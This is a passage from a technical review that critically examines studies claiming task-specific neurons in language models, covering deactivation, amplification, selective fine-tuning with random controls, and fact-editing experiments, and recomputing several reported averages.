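The last column gives their combined specificity score. They report 14.0 for their own method, but their averages give 43.0 − 30.0 = 13.0. (The eight target accuracies in the same table average 14.2, not 13.8, which would lower the score to 12.6.) Their method clearly beats the others, and restricting the score to special tokens seems to help. But the other tasks lose 30 points on average, compared with 43 for the target. That is far from the minimal impact on other tasks that Song and colleagues' definition of task-specific neurons requires.

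The full matrix shows which tasks suffer. The numbers are the percentage of its original accuracy that each task keeps, so low numbers mean heavy damage:

| Neurons deactivated | Question answering | Tweet sentiment | Legal sentences | News topics | Tweet emotion | Clarifying questions | Cause and effect | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | **2** | 18 | 25 | 18 | 32 | 74 | 73 | 101 |
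| Tweet sentiment | 24 | **5** | 15 | 35 | 12 | 49 | 36 | 62 |
| Legal sentences | 19 | 24 | **21** | 21 | 31 | 59 | 73 | 97 |
| News topics | 19 | 49 | 19 | **6** | 58 | 80 | 84 | 72 |
| Tweet emotion | 22 | 12 | 12 | 13 | **6** | 70 | 57 | 84 |
| Clarifying questions | 100 | 30 | 29 | 67 | 83 | **26** | 70 | 52 |
| Cause and effect | 81 | 34 | 27 | 20 | 61 | 70 | **66** | 69 |
| Medical questions | 115 | 36 | 54 | 49 | 104 | 37 | 64 | **58** |

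In five of the eight rows, deactivating a task's neurons damages that task more than any other. The columns show that the same five tasks, and no others, are damaged most by deactivating their own neurons. With no specificity, we would expect a task's neurons to damage that task most in only about one of the eight rows, so the result suggests some specificity.

The three exceptions are legal sentences, cause and effect, and medical questions. Deactivating the cause-and-effect neurons lowered accuracy on cause and effect from 54.4 to 35.7 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on news topics from 66.2 to about 13 per cent. It also hurt performance on legal sentences and tweet sentiment more than on cause and effect.

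The cleanest double dissociation is between question answering and medical questions, a task in which the model decides whether two questions match. Deactivating either task's neurons nearly halves or destroys performance on that task. This is the only one of the 28 pairs in which both tasks keep more than 90 per cent of their accuracy when the other's neurons are deactivated. At the other extreme, tweet sentiment and tweet emotion also meet the formal condition for a double dissociation, but deactivating either task's neurons leaves the other with only 12 per cent of its accuracy.

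Song and colleagues attribute this last result to the similarity of the two tasks, since both classify emotional content. The rest of the row makes that doubtful. Deactivating the emotion neurons leaves 12 per cent of the original accuracy on sentiment, but also just 12 per cent on legal sentences and 13 per cent on news topics.

A different division fits the matrix better. Unlike the other five tasks, the last three (clarifying questions, cause and effect, medical questions) require judging how two texts are related. Deactivating neurons selected for one of the five leaves the other four with 24 per cent of their accuracy on average, but leaves the three relation tasks with 71 per cent. Deactivating neurons selected for a relation task leaves about 60 per cent in both groups. This grouping comes from looking at the numbers, so it is only tentative, but it suggests that sets of tasks share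 neurons, rather than each of the eight tasks having its own.

### Losing the task or losing the format

As in the study of legal reasoning, lost knowledge can't explain some of these accuracies, because they are too far below chance. Accuracy fell to 3.3 per cent on tweet sentiment and 16.4 per cent on legal sentences, although each task has only two labels.

In the examples that Song and colleagues print, the model after deactivation answers a tweet with a line about pop stars, and a question whose answer is "seven" with a description of the Andes. The text is fluent, and the model's perplexity on general instructions, a measure of how badly it predicts text, barely changes, from 3.48 before deactivation to between 3.34 and 3.68 after it.

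They take this as evidence that the neurons serve the task rather than language in general. Another reading is that the neurons let the model follow the pattern of the prompt, in which a label comes after each separator. That would explain the fluent but irrelevant text, the accuracies far below chance and the heavy damage to other tasks, which all use the same prompt structure. It would also fit the method, which selects neurons at the separators. Counting how often the model still gives a valid label, even a wrong one, would distinguish the two readings.

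Amplification is a useful check because it cannot succeed by breaking the format. Song and colleagues multiplied the selected activations by 1.5 or 2. If the selected neurons perform a task, one might expect more activity to improve performance, at least where there is room for improvement. The combined score, which is the gain on the target task minus the average change on the others, was −3.7 for the selected neurons and −3.1 for random neurons.

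That comparison depends on an average that does not match the table's entries. Song and colleagues report an average target accuracy of 54.0, but the eight values average 55.9. Using 55.9 would give −1.8 and put their method slightly ahead of random. Both averages are below the intact model's 56.8, so the target tasks did not improve on average.

The effect of amplifying neurons depended mostly on the task measured. Amplifying any of the eight sets improved performance on cause and effect and worsened it on legal sentences and news topics. Cause and effect gained most from its own neurons, 5.1 points, which is the best evidence of specificity in the amplification results. Amplifying the question answering neurons also helped question answering more than any other task. For each of the other six sets, some other task did better than the target task.

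### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 46 tasks and six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They sorted the tasks into four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain:

- Language has 8 tasks, on agreement between words, word endings, categories of nouns and words such as "any" that need a negation.
- Formal reasoning has 20, on arithmetic, logic and short Python programs.
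- Physical reasoning has 9, such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning has 9, such as what a person feels after losing a competition.

(They note that nobody has tested many of these tasks against brain recordings, so the sorting is partly a hypothesis.)

For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then ran the model on a different task and set those neurons to the values they take on that task's alternative prompt. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

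| Domain | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop caused by other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The middle column gives results along the rows of the matrix, and the last column gives results down its columns. Language is separate from the rest in both directions in all six models. This is a far better double dissociation than any in Song and colleagues' eight-task matrix.

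The evidence is weak for social reasoning, where deactivating one task's neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9 points and neither comparison reached statistical significance (p = 0.074 and 0.146). This result has little effect on the within-domain average of 25.9 points because that average weights every pair of tasks equally, and 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs are in formal reasoning. Weighting each domain equally would give an average of 19.1 points, still about eight times the drop on tasks in other domains.

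Han and colleagues also tested free writing with one question, asking Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Setting the language neurons to zero left the physics correct but made the grammar faulty, while setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero left the grammar fine but made the physics wrong. The example is vivid, but a single question is weak evidence, and they deactivated 5 per cent of neurons instead of 0.1 per cent to make the effect visible.

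### Specific to a domain, not to a task

None of this shows that a single task has its own neurons. Han and colleagues left out the diagonal of the matrix because, they argued, deactivating a task's own neurons would trivially lower its performance. That was reasonable for their question about domains, but without the diagonal we cannot compare how much deactivating a task's neurons harms that task with how much it harms neighbouring tasks.

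Their main result counts against task specificity. Deactivating the neurons selected for one formal task lowers scores on the others by 32.0 points on average. By Song and colleagues' definition, the neurons for two-digit addition would not be specific to addition, because they matter so much to other formal tasks. They could still be specific in a weaker sense if deactivating them lowered the addition score much more, say by 60 points.

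Some of the drop within domains also comes from nearly identical tasks. The arithmetic tasks include two-number and three-number addition, each in digits and in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a word like "this" or "these" agrees with its noun. A 20-point drop on one of these agreement tasks when another's neurons are deactivated is weak evidence about language as a whole. Separate averages for pairs of domains, such as arithmetic and logic or arithmetic and code, would show how far neuron sharing extends.

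How specific a set appears also depends on its size. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with more neurons:

| Share of neurons deactivated | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Deactivating 5 per cent of neurons, the share that Song and colleagues use, lowers scores by 16.6 points even on tasks from other domains. So part of the damage to other tasks in Song and colleagues' matrix may come from deactivating so many neurons. Leng and Xiong deactivate 10 per cent, which would probably be even less specific, so their isolated diagonal is more surprising. A fair comparison would deactivate 0.1 per cent of neurons with each of the three selection methods and use the same tasks.

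As with the language tasks, the effect depends on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. Setting formal neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered scores on other formal tasks by only 6.2 points instead of 32.9. Scores in other domains still fell by less than one point.

### Vocabulary, label words and prompt format

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, while social questions mention people and feelings, and their answers differ in vocabulary too. A neuron could be important to all the physical tasks because it responds to words for materials, without doing any physical reasoning. The seventh premise in the chain from score to specificity, that the difference comes from the work each task requires, depends on ruling out such explanations.

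Han and colleagues ran two controls, which tested the overlap between the selected neurons, not the effects of deactivation. They first applied the same method to GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both prompts of a pair correctly 77 per cent of the time in language, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time in the three reasoning domains. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but GPT-2 did worse because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. If shared vocabulary were enough to make the selected neurons group by domain, they should have done so in GPT-2 too, since it also processes words for objects and feelings. GPT-2's neurons did separate language from the other domains, but most of the structure disappeared when Han and colleagues removed the language tasks.

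This is good evidence that the domains do not come from the prompts alone, but weaker evidence about where they do come from. When a model gives the same answer to both prompts, there is hardly any difference for attribution patching to measure, so the selected neurons may be largely noise. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the main models, and may differ from them in how it handles prompt templates as well as in reasoning. A large model can represent both the vocabulary and the reasoning, so comparing it with GPT-2 does not show which of the two the large model's neurons follow.

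For the second control, they measured how similar each pair of tasks' prompts were in wording or meaning, and grouped the tasks by this similarity. They then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with sentence embeddings (which represent the meaning of whole sentences), 0.36 with averaged word embeddings, 0.12 with counts of shared words, and 0.04 with Qwen2.5-32B's own static token embeddings.

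They also fitted a regression that predicts the neuron overlap of two tasks from their prompt similarity and whether they belong to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain predicted 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations more overlap with the three similarity measures based on words or tokens, but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which is small but still significant. Similarity in meaning therefore explains more of the pattern than word counts do. The drop may partly reflect shared reasoning, though, because two tasks that require the same reasoning often have similar meanings, and the regression then attributes their overlap to meaning.

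Neither control directly addresses the fact that many tasks share a type of answer. At least twelve of the twenty formal tasks have numbers as answers, in digits or in words. Attribution patching removes neurons that favour numbers in general, because these affect both answers alike, but it does not remove a neuron that favours "7" over "2". Such a neuron would help with addition, equations and predicting the output of a Python loop, so deactivating it would lower performance on all three. It would then count as a formal-reasoning neuron, even though it might only affect which number the model writes.

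Prompt format is a problem mainly for physical reasoning. Seven of its nine tasks use the same question and layout, with two worked examples before the target. In the other two, the answer flips when one word of the question changes, such as "easier" to "harder", just as the answers to most of the logic tasks flip when "right" changes to "wrong". If format determined which neurons tasks share, these two tasks should share more neurons with logic than with floating and sinking. The existing data would be enough to check this.

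A cleaner experiment would vary task and format separately:

| | Labels "positive" and "negative" | Labels "A" and "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | Select neurons here | Same task, new labels |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Same task, new texts | Same task, new texts and labels |
| Topic of the same tweets | – | New task, same texts |

Deactivating neurons specific to sentiment should hurt performance in all four sentiment cells but not on the topic task. If the neurons respond to the label words instead, deactivating them should have no effect when the labels are changed to "A" and "B". If they respond to the language of tweets, deactivating them should hurt the topic task as well. None of the three studies uses this design. Leng and Xiong come closest, with two datasets for each task, and their result suggests that the neurons are specific to the dataset rather than the task.

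### Grammar tasks in circuits

Language stood out most clearly in the deactivation experiments, but findings from circuit studies are more mixed on what language tasks share. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared five models on ten tasks. Five tasks were *formal*, concerning the correct form of language, and five were *functional*, such as reasoning and recalling facts. ("Formal" here means almost the opposite of what it means in Han and colleagues' "formal reasoning".) Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, which are much coarser units than neurons.

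The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, as one would expect if language had its own circuits. But the circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so by this measure there was no single network for language.

A second measure, cross-task faithfulness, gave a different answer. Hanna and colleagues kept the circuit for one task intact, replaced everything outside it with values from a contrasting prompt, and measured the model on another task. This is close to the reverse of deactivation, because it tests whether a set of units is enough for another task rather than whether that task needs them. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type.

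The two results are compatible. Suppose that two circuits have 100 connections each and share 15. Their overlap is 15/185, or about 8 per cent, but those 15 could account for most of each circuit's effect on its task. The published version of the study similarly suggests that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, even if not every task strictly needs all of them.

This broadly agrees with Han and colleagues on the separation between language and reasoning. The two studies differ on how much the language tasks have in common, perhaps because they compare different units, and perhaps because Han and colleagues include several versions of the same agreement test.

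How much two grammar tasks share may also depend on which grammatical phenomena they test. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found one highly localised mechanism for filler-gap dependencies, as in "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of "buy". It found no unified mechanism for negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" that need a negation or something like it. Han and colleagues include a task on these words in their language domain, so their average of 20.4 points may cover both tasks that share a great deal and tasks that share very little.

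In the same study, components found by activation patching also worked on sentences from outside the distribution used to find them, while distributed alignment search, a supervised method, tended to overfit to narrow sets of sentences. The closest equivalent test for task neurons is to measure how one dataset's neurons affect its partner dataset, such as how AmazonFood's neurons affect SST-2. Leng and Xiong did this and described the effect as clearly weaker than on the dataset used to select the neurons.

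## Fine-tuning only the selected neurons

Fine-tuning only the selected neurons tests whether changing them is enough to teach the model a task, whereas deactivating them tests whether the model needs them for a task it can already do. Leng and Xiong ran both experiments and treated the fine-tuning experiment as further evidence that the selected neurons are task-specific.

### The procedure

1. Compute the gradient score of every neuron on the task's data.
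2. Select the top k per cent, which is 10 per cent in Leng and Xiong's study.
3. Run a batch of training examples forwards and backwards, as in ordinary training, to get the gradient for every weight.
4. Set the gradient to zero for all weights that don't belong to a selected neuron, and update the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the training data, then test the model on new examples.
6. As a random control, train the same number of randomly chosen neurons, starting from the same model.

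For a weight matrix W, step 4 in its simplest form is

W ← W − η(∇W ⊙ M)

where ∇W is the gradient, η is the learning rate (the size of each step), and M is a mask with 1 for trainable weights and 0 for frozen ones. The frozen weights still take part in every forward pass, so the trained neurons can use everything that the rest of the model computes.

Llama-2-7b has 35,226 neurons in a 10 per cent selection. Each has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so training all three changes about 433 million weights, or 6.4 per cent of the model. Leng and Xiong define a neuron as a column of a single matrix, so they may have trained fewer weights, but even one vector per neuron would be 144 million.

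As in the deactivation experiment, the table gives average accuracy for classification and average Rouge-L for generation. The last column shows the intact model from that experiment, which had been fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks.

| Model and type of task | Before training | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained | Fine-tuned on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, classification | 53.3 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
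| Llama-2-7b, generation | 19.8 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 45.6 |
| Bloom-7b1, classification | 53.6 | 55.0 | 81.2 | 85.7 |
| Bloom-7b1, generation | 19.4 | 21.0 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

Training the selected neurons beat the random control on all twelve datasets in both models. In Llama-2-7b, it achieved 87 per cent of the mixture's gain in classification and 67 per cent in generation. The advantage over random neurons was smallest on AmazonFood, at 3 points, where the untrained model already scored 85.2. It was largest on MNLI, at 47.8 points. (They also trained different shares of the neurons, and used the method to limit forgetting when a model learns several tasks in turn.)

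These gaps are much larger than the ones from deactivation, but fine-tuning tests whether the selected neurons are enough to learn a task, while deactivation tests whether a trained model needs them. On MNLI, training only the selected neurons raised accuracy from 35.3 to 82.5, nearly as high as the mixture model's 84.8. Yet the mixture model, which had learned the task with more of its weights, could mostly do without those neurons and still reached 73.3 with them set to zero. On E2E, the data-to-text task, by contrast, deactivation removed four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning, while training the selected neurons alone achieved only about two fifths of it.

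### From better training to location

Training the selected neurons works better than training random ones. The argument for location is that the selected neurons must have been better able to learn the task because they already carried out its computation, so the task is located in them.

The claim about why the selected neurons were better suited to fine-tuning is weak, because neurons can also have a high gradient score when changing their weights would lower the loss quickly, whatever they did before.

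Let v be a neuron's output vector and G the gradient of the loss with respect to v. To first order, one training step on v lowers the loss by

η|G|²

If we add up activation times gradient over all tokens and examples, signs included, the result is v · G, as the derivation of the score showed. This product can't be larger in size than |v| · |G|, so

|G| ≥ score / |v|

A high score therefore guarantees a large weight gradient, unless v is very long. For example, if two neurons have output vectors of length 1 and scores of 0.06 and 0.006, one step on the first with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.00036. The guaranteed reduction for the second is a hundred times smaller. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each weight, reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

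The guarantee weakens if the researcher takes absolute values before adding up the scores, because the weight gradients of different examples can cancel while the scores do not. The converse is not guaranteed, because a neuron with a score of zero can still be worth training. It could be very active on the task while its output vector currently has no effect on the answer. Training could then turn the vector in a useful direction and make the neuron important.

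So training the selected neurons should improve accuracy faster than training random ones, even if the computation for the task happens elsewhere. Suppose that attention heads in layer 12 compare two sentences and add the result to the residual stream, but the model doesn't use this result when prompted for a label. Training a neuron in layer 20 to respond to the result and raise the probability of the right label might improve accuracy a lot, but the comparison would still happen in layer 12.

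Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b scored 35.3 per cent on MNLI, barely above chance. If the attribution scores came from this model, some of the highest-scoring neurons could be ones that pushed it towards wrong answers, because the scores are absolute values and do not distinguish harmful neurons from helpful ones. Correcting such neurons would be an efficient way to lower the loss.

Leng and Xiong also report how training each set of neurons affected the other datasets. Most values on the diagonal, where the neurons had been selected for the dataset being tested, were clearly higher than the rest of their row and column. The exceptions were AmazonFood, SST-2, E2E and CommonGen, which they attribute to limited room for improvement. But they do not say which data they used to train each set. If they trained the MNLI neurons on MNLI and the Paws neurons on Paws, a strong diagonal would be expected,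 because training on a dataset usually helps most with that dataset, whichever neurons are trained. A test of whether location matters would keep the data fixed by training on MNLI in three separate runs, one with MNLI's neurons, one with those of Paws and one with those of AmazonFood. If training MNLI's neurons improved performance on MNLI no more than training the others did, the selection would only have found neurons that are easy to train.

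### A random control that hardly learned

The random control did surprisingly badly. After training, Llama-2-7b's accuracy was 45.6 per cent on QQP and 47.8 per cent on Paws. Both tasks have two labels, so always giving the more common one would score at least 50 per cent, and training would normally teach a model at least which label that is. On MNLI, the random control scored 34.7 per cent, slightly lower than before training. Its score changed by no more than 5 points on any of the twelve datasets.

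This looks like a model that has barely changed, even though the training could adjust hundreds of millions of weights. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, show that far fewer random weights can be enough. They froze a model except for a random selection of individual weights and trained only those. The table gives their accuracy for Llama-2-7b on SST-2, the film reviews, and on RTE, a two-label task on inference between sentences:

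| Share of weights trained | Approximate number | SST-2 | RTE | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 billion | 94.7 | 85.9 | 0.000001 (SST-2), 0.00001 (RTE) |
| 1% | 67 million | 95.4 | 85.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 6.7 million | 95.5 | 85.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 670,000 | 95.5 | 85.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 67,000 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 0.05 |

Training 67,000 randomly chosen weights gave about the same score on SST-2 as training all of them, and a score only 2.9 points lower on RTE. Leng and Xiong's random control reached 80.3 on SST-2, although it probably involved training thousands of times as many weights.

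### The learning rate as an explanation

The learning rates in the last column of the table may explain this. Each time Xu and Zhang cut the number of trained weights to a tenth, they needed a learning rate five to ten times as high. On OPT, another family of models, their sparsest masks worked best at rates of up to 0.1. The other methods they tested quickly diverged at such rates.

A first-order estimate gives the same pattern. If one training step on all weights lowers the loss by η|∇L|², the same step on a random fraction p of them lowers it by only about p times as much. With 1 per cent of the weights, training at the usual learning rate would need about a hundred times as many steps. One can instead raise the learning rate, as long as training stays stable. Xu and Zhang prove that, in a linear regression model, a random mask shrinks the curvature of the loss roughly in proportion to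 p. The highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest curvature, so it rises as fewer weights are trained.

They also measured this in language models, where sparser masks gave a flatter loss and the trained weights ended up further from their starting values. On SST-2, low learning rates performed badly with sparse masks at first, but performance kept rising with more training, so the models trained at low rates had not yet finished learning.

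The same could have happened in Leng and Xiong's control. Their two sets contain the same number of neurons, so the number of weights cannot explain the gap by itself. But if the selected neurons have much larger weight gradients, a learning rate that suits them could be far too low for the random ones. Leng and Xiong do not state the learning rate or say whether they tuned it separately for each set. A rate that was too high would probably have damaged the random-neuron model, but its scores stayed close to the untrained model's.

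The comparison with random masks is limited because Xu and Zhang trained only the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, and they picked single weights scattered across each matrix. When they trained whole columns instead, accuracy was lower and fell faster as the number of trainable weights shrank. Training whole neurons is more like training columns, so random neurons may be worse than random weights. Xu and Zhang also warn that random masks may not work as well on tasks harder than the ones they tested.

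However, an experiment in Leng and Xiong's appendix makes the weak control harder to accept. They trained one model on AmazonFood, QQP and MNLI together and tested it on SST-2, Paws and GPTNLI. They fixed how much the trained neurons overlapped with those selected for the test datasets, and otherwise chose neurons at random. With an overlap of only 10 per cent, the model averaged 80.2 on the test datasets, compared with 80.7 when they trained the neurons selected for the three training datasets.

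Chance would give an overlap of about 5 to 18 per cent, depending on how much the three lists on each side have in common. The neurons that produced the 80.2 were therefore close to random with respect to the test datasets. In the main experiment, random neurons trained directly on SST-2, Paws and GPTNLI averaged only 54.3. The appendix experiment may have trained up to three times as many neurons, and it combined three datasets, but these differences seem too small to explain why training near-random neurons on other datasets gave a much higher score than training random neurons on the test datasets themselves.

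A fair control would use the best learning rate for each set of neurons and train each set until performance stopped improving. It would also match the random neurons to the selected ones by layer and activation size, as in the deactivation test. If the performance gap disappeared, the selected neurons' only advantage would be that they trained faster. If it remained, they would have an advantage that more training could not make up for, though this could still be good access to information from elsewhere in the model.

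### Neurons that move in a trial run

*Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) selects neurons by how much their weights change during fine-tuning. Its method, NeFT, first fine-tunes all the weights of a model for a while. It then compares each neuron's weights before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction of a weight vector has not changed, and selects the neurons with the lowest similarity. Finally, NeFT returns to the original model and trains only those neurons.

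They tested this on translation and summarisation with the chat version of Llama-2-7b, training only the up and down matrices because of software limits. The table gives BLEU scores for four of the translation experiments. LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning with fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices.

| Method | Share of weights trained | English–Chinese, 20,000 examples | English–Chinese, 100,000 | Hindi–Chinese, 4,500 | English–Māori, 10,000 |
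|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 22.2 | 26.4 | 6.2 | 14.5 |
| All up and down matrices | 41% | 24.4 | 27.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| LoRA | 9% | 27.2 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| NeFT | 9% | 28.7 | 30.5 | 10.7 | 13.9 |

NeFT did best in most of their experiments. Its win over full fine-tuning is less impressive because full fine-tuning also scored 5 points below LoRA with 20,000 English–Chinese examples. This suggests that training all the weights worked poorly with such a small dataset or with the chosen settings.

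None of the four baselines trains random neurons, but one experiment makes a similar comparison. Xu and colleagues started with the neurons that had changed most, which held 3 per cent of the weights, and added either the next most changed neurons or the least changed ones. Adding the next most changed raised BLEU slightly, from 28.3 to 28.7, while adding more and more of the least changed ones lowered it. This suggests that the choice of neurons matters to some extent, as well as the number trained.

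The selection doesn't need to be precise, however. Neurons chosen after only 800 steps of trial training scored 28.5, compared with 28.7 for neurons chosen after full training. Lists selected using two separate sets of English–Chinese data shared 63 to 76 per cent of their neurons, and both worked about equally well for training on the second set. Even training 0.4 per cent of the weights gave a score of 27.2.

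These results fit the trainability explanation well. NeFT selects neurons by how much training changes the direction of their weights, regardless of what they did for the task in the original model. If neurons chosen this way train well, neurons with high gradient scores could also train well without having done the task before. Measuring how much the two selections overlap on the same task would be a direct check.

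### Gradient scores without an advantage

*Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a much less favourable result for the gradient score. The researchers looked for neurons that help a model translate in several domains, such as law and medicine. They first computed each neuron's average gradient score in each domain.

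In a second step, they sorted each neuron's scores into bins and calculated the mutual information between the bin and the domain of the text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They selected the 1 per cent of neurons with high mutual information across all domains and called them "consensus-aligned".

The name does not fit the measure very well. If a neuron has exactly the same score in every domain, its mutual information with the domain is zero, so the second step favours neurons whose importance varies with the domain. Jiang and colleagues describe the selected neurons as capturing both general translation patterns and domain-specific details, but only the first step, the gradient score, selects for neurons that matter to translation in general.

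They trained three models, with a random control in each. The table shows BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translating from German to English. Two of its rows come from an ablation study, which removed one of the two selection steps at a time:

| Neurons trained | IT | Law | Medicine | Subtitles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 38.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Random | 41.7 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
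| Top 1% by gradient score alone | 46.2 | 40.6 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Mutual information without the gradient-score filter | 48.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| Both steps | 54.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| All weights | 47.2 | 56.3 | 51.4 | 42.1 | 49.3 |

With both steps, selective fine-tuning beat the random control by 7.9 points on average and full fine-tuning by 1.8. But training the neurons with the highest gradient scores alone was no better than training random ones, and slightly worse than not training at all. This last setup is the closest match to Leng and Xiong's method, but it did not reproduce their large advantage over random neurons.

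The setting differs in ways that could explain this. Jiang and colleagues trained 1 per cent of neurons instead of 10, in a model that could already translate well, and on several domains at once. They used only 2,000 examples to train the neurons, compared with 10,000 for the methods that don't select neurons. They also count columns of the down matrix as neurons, which correspond to positions in the residual stream rather than hidden units. The ablation covers only one model and one language pair, but it shows that a high gradient score does not reliably make a neuron a good choice for training.

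Unlike in Leng and Xiong's control, training random neurons clearly changed the model here, lowering Llama-2-7b-chat's BLEU on IT texts from 38.7 to 25.5. So training random neurons can fail because they hardly learn or because what they learn makes the model worse. A single learning rate could produce either failure, depending on how well it suits the neurons.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the weights changed during training. The neurons selected by their two-step method changed more than random neurons in all three matrices and at every depth. They interpret this as "higher optimization potential", which roughly means that these neurons are easier to train. The larger changes add little evidence that the neurons held the model's translation ability before training.

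### Language neurons and transfer between languages

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that choosing which neurons to fine-tune made no difference. They wanted to improve models' performance in languages with less training data by training them on English examples. Their main method selects neurons that are active in few languages, measured by how unevenly each neuron's probability of a positive activation is spread across the languages. This method uses no gradients, so the results test selective fine-tuning in general rather than gradient attribution.

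They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 English examples of inference between sentences and tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu:

| Feed-forward neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Neurons of the test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random, 10 per layer | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

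The differences are very small. Mondal and colleagues suggest that language neurons also have other functions, so adjusting them does not have an isolated effect on the language. They also tried changing the neurons' activations while the model ran, for example by fixing them at their average on text in the test language, and found no consistent improvement.

The fine-tuning experiment had little chance of showing a difference between the language neurons and random ones. Along with the chosen neurons, Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers and the final classification layer, which can learn the task even if the feed-forward neurons aren't trained. They say that training the attention layers was already effective. Equal scores therefore don't show that the language neurons would perform the same as random ones if no other weights were trained.

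A second problem is that the training examples were in English. A neuron chosen because it is active on Vietnamese and rarely on other languages may hardly be active on English sentences. The gradient for its output weights is proportional to its activation, so English examples would barely train those weights. Testing whether fine-tuning Vietnamese neurons is a good way to teach a model a task in Vietnamese would require Vietnamese training examples, which Mondal and colleagues deliberately left out because they were studying transfer without such data.

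### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between location and training more directly, by examining whether a fact is easiest to change in the layer where the model seems to store it.

The researchers located facts by causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then ran the noisy prompt again, but restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token. If the probability of "Seattle" rose, those outputs carried information about the fact.

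They then edited each of 652 facts at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes the down matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If the best place to edit a fact were where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with strong tracing effects.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

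Across all combinations of editing method and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in edit success beyond what the layer explained. It helped most when the edit was designed to resemble tracing, by teaching the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompt. With ROME, there may have been little variation for tracing to explain, because edits were more than 96 per cent successful on average at every layer tested except the last. The layer may therefore explain so much mainly because edits fail at the last one. But the result also held for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, where the layer explained much less of the variation.

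Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in only some. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. If the same is true of tasks, a model could learn MNLI by fine-tuning any of many sets of neurons, including sets it did not use for the task before.

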